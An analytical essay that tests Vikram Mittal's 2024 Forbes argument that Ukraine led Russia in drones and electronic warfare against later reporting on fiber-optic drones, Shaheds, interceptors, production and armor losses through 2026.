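# Vikram Mittal on the lessons of drone warfare in Ukraine

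## Who Vikram Mittal is, and his 2024 case that Ukraine led in drones

Vikram Mittal is an American engineer and Army Reserve officer who teaches at the United States Military Academy at West Point and writes about military technology for *Forbes*. His subjects include the war between Russia and Ukraine, which began when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and widened into a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies use drones, or uncrewed aircraft, to watch the enemy, direct artillery and carry explosives into targets. They also use electronic warfare to jam, fake or locate the enemy's radio, video and navigation signals. In August 2024 Mittal argued that Ukraine had overtaken Russia in both drones and electronic warfare. Most of his reasons concerned factories, companies and procurement.

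### An engineer who models combat

Vikram Mittal is an associate professor in West Point's Department of Systems Engineering and directs its systems engineering program, according to the school's profile *Dr Vik Mittal*. He has degrees in aeronautics from Caltech and engineering sciences from Oxford, and a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT. Before West Point, he worked in the vehicles and robotics group of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization. He is a combat veteran and a lieutenant colonel in the Reserve, and he teaches subjects including combat modeling, decision analysis and engines.

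He has contributed to *Forbes* since 2020. The views in his columns are his own, not those of the Army or West Point. He writes as an engineer interpreting public sources, such as press reports from the front and published studies. Public information about this war is patchy because both governments guard their loss figures.

His academic work is more formal. In Mittal, Lesinski and Dabkowski's *Modeling the Effects of a Cyber-Attack on the Tactical Edge*, a paper whose latest references date from June 2018, three West Point instructors asked what happens to a small infantry unit when an enemy interferes with its electronics. Their tool was the Infantry Warrior Simulation, or IWARS, a program in which simulated soldiers move, look and shoot according to set rules and a measure of chance. IWARS had no way to represent a cyber-attack (a term the paper stretches to cover jamming), so they split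 the problem in two. They first wrote the probability that the attack works as a product:

P(success) = P(detection) × P(exploitation)

The probability that the attack works is the chance that the enemy notices a signal times the chance that he can then use it. They then ran the same mission twice, once as if the attack had failed and once as if it had worked completely, and averaged the two results, weighted by that probability.

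One of their two cases involves a drone. A rifle squad has to walk back through a town to its vehicles, and four enemy soldiers are waiting in ambush on the main street. The squad leader first flies a small drone down that street. If the video shows the ambush, the squad takes a side street, and the ambushers have to leave their positions and fight on the move. In the jammed version, the enemy adds enough noise to the video to hide the ambush but not enough to make the squad leader distrust the picture, so the squad walks into the ambush. Over 100 runs of each version, average deaths in the squad rose from 3.07 to 5.21, and its share of wins fell from 100% to 89%. Expected deaths are 3.07 + 2.14p, where p is the probability that the attack works, so a jammer that works half the time adds about one death on average.

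The gap is roughly ten times the sampling error, so luck in the simulation doesn't explain it. Much of it follows from the modelers' assumptions that the noise always hides the ambush and that the squad leader always believes what he sees, so the extra deaths are not very surprising. The case is still useful because it isolates the harm a bad picture can do. The drone carries no weapon and nobody shoots it down, yet the squad loses two more soldiers because its leader relied on that picture. Mittal and colleagues added that most drones of the time could not detect or overcome jamming, and they suggested quieter aircraft, jamming detectors and stronger transmitters. They also cited Ukraine, where Russian hackers had used cellphone networks to track army units.

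### The drones and what each one does

A *reconnaissance drone* finds and watches targets and corrects the fire of other weapons. The standard Russian example is the Orlan-10, a small fixed-wing aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones on the Front Line for Ukraine's Counteroffensive* describes it as a key way Russia locates valuable equipment and then calls in artillery or attack drones.

A *loitering munition* is a weapon that can circle an area before diving on a target. Russia's Lancet is the best known in this war. According to the Kyiv Independent, an Orlan-10 or similar drone finds the target, and a crew then uses a catapult to launch a Lancet, which has a stated top speed of about 300 kilometers per hour. If artillery fires instead, the reconnaissance drone can stay overhead while its operator reports where the shells land. Both kinds of attack start with the reconnaissance drone,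 so blinding it also makes Lancet attacks much harder.

*First-person view (FPV) drones* are smaller. The pilot steers by live video, usually flying the drone and its explosive charge straight into the target. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukrainian forces have used them for precise attacks on tanks and armored personnel carriers.

The last kind, the *long-range strike drone*, flies hundreds of kilometers on a one-way trip. Russia's main model is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran. Mittal's August 2024 column lists the Shahed and the Lancet together as loitering munitions. Both destroy themselves when they attack, but their uses differ considerably. Hambling (2022), in *Russian Videos Reveal New Details Of Its Loitering Munitions*, found that Russia aimed Shaheds mainly at Ukraine's power grid and sent the smaller, more accurate Lancet-3 against battlefield targets.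 Jamming also affects them differently. A Shahed flying to programmed coordinates needs no pilot, so it has no control link to cut, although jamming can still disrupt its satellite navigation.

### How jamming defeats a radio-controlled drone

A pilot flies a radio-controlled drone over two links: one carries commands from the controller to the drone, and the other carries video back. Many drones also receive satellite navigation signals such as GPS. Jamming attacks the receiver at the end of any of these links. Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare* describes jamming as one transmitter overpowering or disrupting the waveform of a hostile radio or radar. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* describes the effect on the receiver, which overloads with noise or false information.

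Distance matters as much as power. In open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so, leaving antennas and terrain aside, the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is

J/S = (Pⱼ / P꜀) × (d꜀ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and P꜀ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's controller, and dⱼ and d꜀ are their distances from the drone. Suppose both transmit with equal power, the pilot is 5 kilometers away and the jammer is 500 meters away. The jamming then arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. It gets worse for the pilot as the drone closes in, because the jammer usually sits near whatever it protects.

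Once the link fails, some drones hover, land or try to fly home, and others crash. *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield* describes the EDM4S, a portable Lithuanian jammer that a soldier points like a rifle. The targeted drone should lose contact with its operator and fall. Blocking only the video can save the drone's target, since an FPV pilot has nothing else to steer by.

To get around jamming, the drone and its controller can "frequency hop", switching channels quickly so that the jammer has to follow them or spread its power thinly over the whole band. The Daily Beast's *The Most Critical Weapon in Ukraine and Israel Isn't Guns. It's Electronics* raises hopping as a possible explanation for how Ukrainian drones got through to strike Russian jammers, though Ukraine kept the real method secret. A more drastic answer is to replace the radio link with a thin glass cable. Sutea (2026)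 reports in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* that these drones first appeared at scale in August 2024, the month of Mittal's column.

Electronic warfare also includes listening for signals. Controllers, radios and cellphones all transmit, so each can reveal its user's position to anyone with the right receiver. Mittal's argument starts with this side of electronic warfare.

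### From Russia's lead in 2014 to Kursk

Mittal (2024), in *Ukraine Is Now Dominating The Drone And Electronic Warfare Domains*, begins with the Russian operation of 2014. Russian electronic warfare units severely disrupted Ukrainian communications and located the units that were trying to communicate. Drones then targeted those units. This combination worked so well, he writes, that many other militaries changed their equipment and methods. He considers Russia the world leader in drones and electronic warfare at that time, especially in the equipment that small units use at the front.

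He places this in Crimea, which is imprecise, because Russian troops took the peninsula in early 2014 with very little fighting. The better-documented cases come from the war that followed in eastern Ukraine. Hudson Institute notes that Russian forces there used a system called Leer-3 and Orlan-10 drones to take over the local cellular network and send fake orders and propaganda to soldiers and civilians. The word "targeted" could also mislead. Koziuk and Sologoub (2026), in *A peek into game-changing drone industry of Ukraine*, recall that drones in 2014 were used mostly for reconnaissance, so the drone generally found the target and another weapon hit it. Neither point weakens the claim that Russia was ahead.

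According to Mittal, Russia began the full-scale war with tactics like those it used in 2014, added more loitering munitions, and used electronic warfare to bring down large numbers of Ukrainian drones. Other reporting supports him on the jamming. The analyst Samuel Bendett told The Record that jamming prevented Ukrainian operators from flying along entire segments of the front. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian jamming also blocked the guidance of American Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by GPS. Ukraine received the shells in March 2022, and a year later they suddenly started missing.

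But after thirty months of full-scale war, Mittal argues, Ukraine was developing and fielding better systems faster than Russia could. His battlefield evidence is the attack on Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered on August 6, 2024. He describes a tactic that Russia did not appear able to counter. As they move into an area, the Ukrainians reportedly use electronic warfare to disable the Russian drones there. They then send in swarms of their own drones to find and strike Russian positions. Ground troops follow and secure the area, and the Ukrainians repeat the sequence farther on.

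This is close to the method Russia used in 2014, now used against Russia, except that the jammers' first job is now to remove the enemy's drones. In terms of the West Point simulation, the defender loses the video that would have shown him which street the enemy was coming down, while the attacker still has his.

Kursk is limited evidence that Ukraine led in drones. Mittal's column appeared on August 21, fifteen days into the operation, and his use of "reportedly" indicates that he was relying on early accounts. The incursion also surprised the Russians, and troops who are not expecting an attack will probably do badly whatever the state of their jammers. The results of the first two weeks therefore cannot show how much of Ukraine's success was due to a technical lead and how much to surprise.

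The Daily Beast offers some independent support from another part of the front. It describes a similar pairing of strikes and jamming in the southern region of Kherson, where Ukrainian forces struck Russian jammers while using their own on a stretch of the front south of the Dnipro River. The analyst Trent Telenko concluded there too that Ukraine was pulling away in the drone and electronic warfare race. Long-range figures for the previous month also favored Ukraine. According to Mind.ua's *In July, Ukraine overtook Russia for the first time*, Hambling published a count in *Forbes* of 520 Ukrainian attack drones sent against Russia in July 2024 and 426 Russian ones sent against Ukraine. But Mittal doesn't use this count, which covers launches in a single month and leaves out the short-range drones at the center of his argument.

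### Mittal's reasons for the change

His first reason is Russia's acquisition process, which covers specifying, developing, testing and buying equipment. Citing a 2014 study by the research organization RAND, Mittal writes that Russia takes so long to develop a new system that it struggles to absorb advances in commercial technology. He thinks this hurts most in drones and electronic warfare, which ought to draw on the latest commercial work in autonomy, artificial intelligence and data science. If a drone takes five years to get from specification to the front, it arrives with a radio and a processor chosen five years earlier, and the enemy's jammers have changed many times since. Mittal doesn't mention it, but autonomy also helps against jamming, because a drone that can recognize its target and steer the last few hundred meters by itself no longer needs the link that a jammer attacks.

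This is also where his evidence is thinnest. A study from 2014 can describe Russia's peacetime habits but not what Russia did in a war that started eight years later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that the Russian military changed its force structure and tactics in 2023 and significantly expanded its use of drones and electronic warfare. Russia also had volunteers working on drones outside the official system. Inside Unmanned Systems reports their complaint that the military industry had not grasped that front-line drones are expendable. The complaint supports Mittal's picture of a slow industry, but the volunteers' work suggests that drones could also reach Russian soldiers outside the official process. Mittal can accept most of this, since he says only that Russia had declined *relative to* Ukraine. Russia could have expanded its drone use quickly and still fallen behind, but showing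 that it did would require comparing the two countries' rates of expansion, and he gives no rate for Russia.

Mittal next turns to mass production. He grants that Russian engineers pioneered these fields and have deep expertise in them, but Russian factories have historically struggled to build in quantity, and much of their capacity went to older systems for export. Before the war, only a limited number of Russian units had modern equipment, and most made do with Soviet-era gear. He thinks that was tolerable in a short war of movement, where a commander can put his best-equipped units at the decisive point. His example is again Crimea, where there was hardly any fighting to test it. It works badly in a war of attrition along a 600-mile front. As a rough estimate, if each jammer protects a kilometer to either side, covering that front takes nearly 500 of them, without allowing for losses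 or a second layer.

Mittal writes that Ukraine had the opposite arrangement. It was building up its defense industry during the war and tied it closely to commercial business, and many firms that had made civilian technology moved into military equipment. By August 2024 he counted over 200 registered companies producing military drones and 50 specializing in electronic warfare. Koziuk and Sologoub write that Ukrainian firms had developed many drone models by 2014 but built few of them, mainly for civilian customers. The company counts are the most concrete figures in Mittal's case. They show that many separate teams were at work, which probably helps when nobody knows which design will survive new jamming. But they are little evidence of output, since 200 workshops could build fewer drones than a handful of large plants, and he gives no Russian figure for comparison.

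The remaining two reasons are that Western allies steadily supplied Ukraine with new systems and technology, and that Western trade embargoes constrained Russia. As a small example of those supplies, donors sent Ukraine hundreds of EDM4S units over two years, according to *The Invisible Russia-Ukraine Battlefield*. But the Excalibur shells were Western too, and they stopped hitting their targets within a year, so equipment from abroad gives an advantage only until the other side adapts.

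Mittal concedes that Russia still obtained critical supplies from China, Iran and other partners despite the embargoes, and claims only that it faced significant shortages in many key areas. The Lancet shows why such shortages could hurt. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* concluded from photographs of downed and captured aircraft that Russia depended on foreign sources for the motor, the image-processing components and the microchips. But those parts had plainly reached the factory, and the Lancet kept flying, which weakens the argument that the embargoes worked. Some parts may have come from stocks that Russia bought before the restrictions, and others presumably came through intermediaries.

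Near the end, Mittal states the general view behind all of these reasons, that modern wars "are won as much in labs and factories" as on the battlefield. He means that the side that improves and builds faster will end up ahead, regardless of who has better equipment today. On that view, Ukraine could lose its lead, as Russia had. By January 2025, in a column that Euromaidan Press summarized in *Forbes: Ukraine, Russia hunt "invisible" fiber-optic drones* (2025), he was describing both armies as searching for ways to detect drones that neither could jam.

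## How the drone race changed after August 2024

In 2025 Mittal described a contest in which neither army kept an advantage for long. His January column on cable-controlled drones, as Euromaidan Press summarizes it, is mostly about how to detect a drone that gives off no radio signal. The propellers work harder to lift the spool of cable, so the drone is louder than an ordinary one. The cable is hard to see, but it reflects infrared light. The Ukrainian company Kara Dag was building a detector with directional microphones to pick up the noise, infrared lasers to sweep the sky, and cameras to detect the reflection. Russian officials had asked their own industry for something similar.

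By mid-2025, Mittal was writing about the Shahed. According to Euromaidan Press's report on his column, Russia had armored the engine and moved the fuel tanks from the wings into the body, so a single hit was less likely to bring the drone down. Shaheds also flew in pairs, one low and one high, to confuse radar, while Lancets hunted the Ukrainian teams that shot Shaheds down. Ukraine reported stopping all 61 drones in one wave on January 25, 2025, but only 52 of 71 on June 25, so the share that got through rose from zero to 27%. Mittal read this as "a shift in both technology and tactics". Two nights are weak evidence of a trend, since the result also depends on the weather, the route and the targets. But the column describes Russia changing its equipment and tactics within months, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 description of a country that adapted too slowly.

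### How a fiber-optic drone works

Most fiber-optic drones are ordinary FPV drones with a different link to the pilot. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025) describes a cylinder, mounted between the frame and the explosive, that holds kilometers of optical fiber. The fiber unwinds behind the drone as it flies, carrying commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Because the spool travels with the drone, the drone doesn't have to drag the fiber it has already laid, which can rest on fields and treetops.

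A drone controlled through a fiber-optic cable has no radio receiver for a jammer to overload, however powerful or close the jammer is. The pilot gets a clear picture right up to impact, and can fly behind hills, into woods or inside a hangar, where a radio link would fade. The cable also protects the drone from friendly jamming. Units in the same sector often switch on jammers without telling each other, and bring down their own side's drones.

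The spool of fiber-optic cable is heavy, so the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. This makes it slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. Soldiers told CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that these drones also take longer to prepare and that discarded cable sometimes wraps around vehicle wheels. Worse, the fiber shines in sunlight and leads back to the launch point, so it can reveal the crew's position. One Ukrainian unit followed the cables to a Russian drone base and struck it.

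The more of a drone's lifting power goes to range, the less explosive it can carry. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), Russian fiber-optic drones reached about 7 kilometers behind the front in early spring 2025 and about 20 by summer, but the longer-range models carried only 1.5 to 3 kilograms of explosive. That is enough to stop a car and injure the people in it. By February 2026, Sutea had reported a Ukrainian model with a range of about 40 kilometers.

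Cables also snag and break, particularly in forests. A researcher quoted in RUSI's *In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won* says that units often send two or three drones on a mission, partly as backup. If one flight in three lost its cable, and the failures were independent, both drones in a pair would fail one time in nine. But the second drone is an unnecessary expense if the first would have arrived anyway.

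### Kursk again

Russia first used these drones in the spring of 2024, according to CEPA, and began using them in large numbers in Kursk that August. In the same weeks that Mittal was citing Kursk as evidence of Ukraine's lead, Russia was bringing in a weapon that helped reverse the result there.

Ukrainian troops in Kursk depended on a single supply route, from the city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha, and their trucks relied on jammers for protection. Russian drone crews could watch the road and hit whatever moved along it. A Ukrainian medic told the Kyiv Independent that "our logistics just collapsed". Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, a ratio he calls unprecedented. Many of the losses were supply trucks and personnel carriers, but they also included American Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. The Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025.

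Fiber-optic drones probably made a large difference, because they bypassed the main protection that vehicles had against FPV attack. But they were not the only cause. Soldiers there also described guided bombs and repeated waves of infantry, and North Korean troops reinforced the Russians. An army that depends on a single road is also vulnerable to almost any weapon that can reach it. A Russian governor claimed, without giving evidence, that the drones had destroyed over $300 million worth of NATO equipment.

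The cable-guided drone's origin matters as much to Mittal's argument as its effect does. The first model to reach the front in quantity, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, came from a volunteer technology project founded by a political scientist, Aleksey Chadaev. Both armies were then considering artificial intelligence as a way around jamming. The Russian developers chose cable instead because automatic targeting was often less reliable than a good pilot and needed more expensive electronics. Mittal could be right that the Russian defense ministry's procurement is slow and still be wrong about Russia as a whole, since this weapon largely bypassed that process.

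Russia sent units of Rubikon, its new center for drone training and development, to Kursk in early 2025 and later moved some of them to eastern Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian crews there used fiber-optic drones to destroy Ukrainian jammers, then sent in cheaper radio-controlled drones, while Russian jammers held off Ukrainian drones. Mittal had credited Ukraine with much the same sequence against Russia in August 2024. The zone in which drones threatened any vehicle grew from up to 2 kilometers from the front in 2024 to at least 10 by the summer of 2025, and some Ukrainian soldiers were carrying supplies forward on foot for up to 14 kilometers. In August 2025 the institute, which generally sympathizes with Ukraine, judged that Russia held the technological advantage at the front.

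Ukraine had been slow to see the need for fiber-optic drones. In March 2025 Kyrylo Veres, one of its best-known drone commanders, estimated that only about one Ukrainian drone unit in ten was using them effectively. Once Ukraine committed to them, its many small manufacturers responded as Mittal would have predicted, and within months the military had approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs. The delay seems to have come from slowness in recognizing the problem, which having many manufacturers doesn't fix.

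### How many drones each side makes

Production figures for this war mix plans, factory capacity and actual deliveries. For example, the often-repeated figure of two million small Russian drones in 2025 comes from a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign intelligence service. He said "up to" two million, and he said it in June of that year, so the figure can only have been the upper limit of a forecast or a plan.

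Launches are better evidence, because Russia can only launch drones it has. Just Security reports that Russia sent more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones against Ukraine in 2025, an average of 4,500 a month. Hambling counted 426 Russian attack drones in July 2024. That is roughly a tenfold increase in a year, or somewhat less if the larger figure includes more decoys. The increase contradicts Mittal's claim that Russian industry struggles to build in quantity, at least for simple aircraft made largely from commercial parts.

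His claim about Ukraine is better supported. Just Security estimates that Ukraine makes six to nine times as many drones per working-age person as Russia. If Russia has about four times as many working-age people, Ukraine's total output would be around one and a half to two times Russia's. UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reported that production of interceptor drones had reached 1,500 a day by January 7, 2026. That rate would yield about 550,000 a year if sustained, but a rate reached in one week doesn't establish how many drones were delivered over a year. The closest evidence of what soldiers actually receive comes from later in 2026, when a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted by the Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine had more short-range drones at the front than Russia.

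Both industries depend heavily on imported parts. In September 2026, Ukraine's industry still relied on foreign suppliers for essential components, and a deputy minister told Laichter that making more of them at home was a question of survival (*Ukraine's defense tech boom needs more than battlefield innovation, deputy minister says*, 2026). Russia gets engines, navigation systems, control boards and many other parts from China, according to Ukrainian intelligence, and shell companies help the suppliers avoid sanctions.

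Mittal's 2024 point about embargoes needs weakening, because restrictions and strikes made Russian drones more expensive and left Russia more dependent on China but did not stop production. For example, Ukrainian drones put Russia's only optical-fiber plant, in Saransk, out of action in May 2025. UNITED24 Media's *A Year After Ukrainian Drone Strikes, Russia’s Only Fiber Optic Factory* gives its former output as about 4 million kilometers a year. At 20 kilometers per drone, that would have been enough for 200,000 drones, though much of it went into ordinary cable. Reporters who posed as buyers for The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?* found that Chinese companies had filled the gap and raised their prices as much as threefold. Demand from data centers is also pushing up the price, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable*.

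### Long-range drones and the interceptors that hunt them

Early Shaheds flew to preset coordinates, so they could hit a power station but not a moving train. During 2025 Russia fitted some Shaheds with cameras and radio modems, which let an operator watch the flight and change course up to 200 kilometers inside Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the next step, a mesh network in which the drones in a group relay signals to one another until they reach the control point. A drone that loses direct contact with its operator can still receive commands through its neighbors, so a jammer has to break several links instead of one. On February 1, 2026, a group of Shaheds networked this way hit a bus carrying miners in the Dnipropetrovsk region and killed at least 12 people. The method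 is costly because Russia has to fly many drones at once, each with its own modem.

In January 2026 Russia put terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, on cheap drones made partly of plywood and foam, and struck vehicles as far as 100 kilometers behind the front. Trade restrictions had failed to keep the terminals out of Russian hands, but on February 1 SpaceX blocked unregistered ones at Ukraine's request, and within days Ukrainian units reported fewer Russian drone flights. One Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute.

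Ukraine's main answer to the Shahed is the *interceptor drone*, a cheap drone built to destroy other drones in the air. Many are modified FPV drones that a pilot steers into the target. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* reports that some cost about $1,000 and reach nearly 200 miles per hour. A Shahed costs up to $50,000 and a Patriot missile more than $5 million, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot costs the defender at least 100 times what the attacker spent. Ten $1,000 interceptors would cost a fifth as much as a $50,000 Shahed, so the defender would spend less than the attacker even if nine missed. The Insider's *Turning the tide on a budget* reports that Russian forces later learned to intercept drones in large numbers in the same way.

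Ukraine can chase a propeller-driven Shahed, but a jet-powered one may be too fast. In the week to December 4, 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026) noted in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia had recently sent dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight raids. Night attacks are more effective, so analysts suspect that Russia was using the daytime flights to train and calibrate automatic guidance. Ukraine has shot down a jet-powered Geran with a laser, which doesn't have to catch its target.

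### Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil

Ukraine's own long-range drones mostly target fuel. In June, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the campaign began in earnest in 2024 and grew drastically in 2026. It quoted an assessment that Ukraine could launch hundreds of long-range weapons almost daily. In all of July 2024, Ukraine had launched 520. Missile Matters' *Ukraine's Deep-Strike Drone Campaign Against Russian Oil Infrastructure* attributes the campaign's success to Kyiv's decision in late 2024 to make long-range drones and small cruise missiles an industrial priority, and to its systematic attacks on Russian air defenses. Ukraine still builds too few heavy missiles and makes up for that with large numbers of lighter weapons. Since March 2026, according to The Insider, Ukraine has regularly reported hits 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers from the front.

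It is harder to establish how much these strikes hurt Russia. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites fuel shortages and disrupted funding for war production in late 2025 but notes that sanctions were working at the same time. A pause in the autumn of 2026 helps separate the two effects. President Trump asked Ukraine on September 13 to stop hitting refineries and repeated the demand on October 10. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, records one more refinery strike on October 15 and then none until October 30. Russian fuel production rose during the pause and fell at its fastest rate of the year once the strikes resumed. Hill writes a private newsletter and openly wants the campaign to continue. Two weeks is also a short test. But sanctions are unlikely to have eased and tightened again in the same two weeks, so the strikes probably explain most of the change.

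That October also exposed a weakness in Mittal's 2024 view of allied technology as a steady advantage for Ukraine. The advantage was still large in 2026, but an American company could reduce it overnight. On October 14 Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had limited some Starlink services. Connections dropped out for 10 to 20 seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), and crews had to cancel some drone missions. A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour covers more than 400 meters in ten seconds, which is too far to fly blind toward a moving truck. The network involved was Starshield, which the Pentagon funds and SpaceX operates, as PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) explains. The limit lasted ten days, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by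 a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*. The reason for it was unclear, though it came four days after Trump's second demand.

### The view in 2026 that Ukraine regained its lead

Some of Ukraine's newer drones guide themselves in the last part of the flight. A pilot flies the drone toward the target, then software locks on to the target in the video image and steers until impact. In May 2026, *Forbes* journalists at a command post in the Kharkiv region watched a Ukrainian crew use such a drone against Russian supply lines, according to the Belarusian news site Charter 97, which retold their report. These drones keep much of the fiber-optic drone's resistance to jamming without the weight of a spool. They also use the commercial artificial intelligence that Mittal expected Russia to adopt slowly.

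The Institute for the Study of War is the main source for the view that Ukraine is ahead again. Fortune (2026) quoted its judgment in April that recent Ukrainian drone innovations had "shifted the battlefield advantage in Ukraine's favor". In May the institute found that Ukraine was retaking more ground than it was losing for the first time since 2023. George Barros, one of its directors, was more guarded, telling *Forbes* that Ukraine appeared to have a "marginal upper hand" in technology and drone innovation. *The Wall Street Journal* also relied partly on the institute, so these reports are less independent of each other than they look. The institute's judgment is more credible because it had said just as plainly in August 2025 that Russia was ahead.

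Its evidence is uneven. Russian casualties rose in early 2026 from an estimated 30,000 a month. Drones cause the vast majority of casualties in this war, but losses also rise when an army attacks more often. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that eight Russians were being killed or wounded for every Ukrainian, up from three in December 2025. Stubb is an ally of Ukraine, and neither army publishes figures that could be used to check his ratio. The territorial gains are easier to verify, but they followed both the Starlink block and the new drones, and the two effects are hard to separate.

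By the end of November the Ukrainian advance had slowed. In *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, Jomini of the West (2026) reported a sixth consecutive period of net Russian territorial losses, the smallest of the six, but no new Ukrainian gains that week. Both can be true if analysts revise their assessment of who holds a contested area. Jomini of the West put the chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength at 80 to 95%.

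Russia has fallen behind in some areas but has kept up in autonomy, where Mittal expected it to struggle. It began developing automatic guidance in 2023, according to Kryzhanivska, and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, choose and attack a target with no operator. On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use automatic guidance. The Institute for the Study of War reported that day that the Kremlin had publicly accepted the risk its long-range strikes pose to foreign embassies (Noonan, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026*).

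## Cheap drones against tanks and artillery

In September 2024, Mittal wrote in *Forbes* that the outcome of the war would probably depend on which side could sustain its artillery fire. Russia was firing around 10,000 rounds a day and Ukraine about 2,000. He returned to the subject in an April column, quoted in NV's *Ukraine focusing on Russian artillery logistics*, writing that artillery "remains the center of the Russian formation", with thousands of guns spread along the front. Ukraine can't realistically hit every gun, so its drones attack the trucks that bring the shells.

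A loaded ammunition truck follows a predictable road and can't easily leave it to dodge a drone. Its cargo leaves little spare weight for protection, and one drone is often enough to set off the shells. Ukrainian crews have hit trucks up to 60 kilometers behind Russian defensive lines. Some crews land the drone beside the road to save its battery, then launch it again when a convoy passes.

Mittal's numbers support this reasoning. He says Russia uses 10,000 to 15,000 shells a day. If each shell weighs 100 pounds and each truck carries five metric tons, that takes roughly 90 to 140 truckloads a day, far fewer targets than thousands of dug-in guns. He claims only a near-term advantage for Ukraine, which seems right, since a gun that runs out of shells can fire again once a truck gets through.

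Tanks are harder to stop, partly because they can carry the improvised armor that a loaded truck can't.

### What it costs to stop a tank

Ukrainian crews need about eight FPV drones on average to disable a tank, according to the military journalist David Axe (Axe (2025), in *One Very Tough Russian Tank Got Hit 25 Times*). At about $500 each, eight drones cost $4,000. For the price of a tank, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Since the beginning of the year the Defense Forces have hit more*, valued over 3,000 Russian tanks at $9 billion or more, using average world prices. That is about $3 million each. The cost-exchange ratio, which is what the attacker spends divided by what the target cost, is then

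$4,000 / $3,000,000 ≈ 0.0013

The drones cost about 1/750 as much as the tank. This figure already accounts for misses, because the average of eight drones includes them.

The tank price is the least reliable number here, because many Russian tanks are refurbished Soviet models, which are surely worth less than the world average. The Russians also tow away and repair some of the disabled tanks. If a tank is worth only $300,000 and half of the disabled ones return to service, the drones cost $8,000 for each tank permanently lost, still less than 3% of its value.

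Crews and time therefore limit this way of stopping tanks more than money does. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, reports that his team took about 15 minutes from request to impact in the best conditions. A tank that drives ten kilometers at 20 kilometers per hour is exposed for half an hour. One crew could attack it twice, so sending eight drones would take four crews. Each crew needs a trained pilot and usually a reconnaissance drone to guide him. According to Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a reconnaissance drone team can have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, so it can't move quickly when the enemy finds it. The average of eight also doesn't account for the hours when jamming keeps every drone on the ground.

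Comparing a drone with the tank it hits also leaves out the effect on the wider attack. A drone that stops the leading tank may delay the whole attack, which can be worth more than the tank. But the tank may also help the attack by using up drones. Axe notes that an armored assault can exhaust a Ukrainian unit's drone supply and force it to switch to less effective weapons.

It takes about two drones to stop a light vehicle such as a motorcycle or golf cart. Stopping 20 motorcycles would therefore take about 40 drones, as many as stopping five tanks.

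### How armor adapted

Early in the war, Russia sent armored vehicles forward in columns, almost always straight at Ukrainian positions. In *Historical Armor Losses*, Powers (2025) blames poor training and coordination for many of the columns' losses. Some drivers ran over their own infantry while retreating. Ukraine also lost heavily when its columns got stuck in Russian minefields during the 2023 counteroffensive.

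As drones multiplied, crews welded metal cages over their tanks and added jammers. In April 2024 a Russian T-72 appeared inside a solid metal shell, and observers called it a "turtle tank". The shell is meant to make a drone explode before it reaches the tank's armor. Trench Art, Axe's newsletter, described the design at the time as barely functional. The turret could turn only a few degrees, and the gaps in the shell looked wide enough for a drone to fly through. Trench Art attributed the tank's survival in its first assault to luck and a probable Ukrainian ammunition shortage.

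Russian infantry also tried to cross open ground faster by riding motorcycles. These assaults were spreading along the front by August 2024, according to The Star's *Charge of the bike brigade* (2024), a reprint from *The New York Times*. A Ukrainian officer described riders who spread out and swerved across a field toward a trench. But Ukrainian drones caught one force, led by 150 motorcycles, while it was still preparing for an assault near Pokrovsk, and the Russians lost 96 bikes and 21 infantry fighting vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*.

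By the summer of 2025 most attacks had become even smaller. Watling describes groups of two to five Russian soldiers who hide their body heat behind thermal sheeting while a command post watches them by drone and directs them by radio. Between August 1 and 24, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometers of the front. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part of the front alone.

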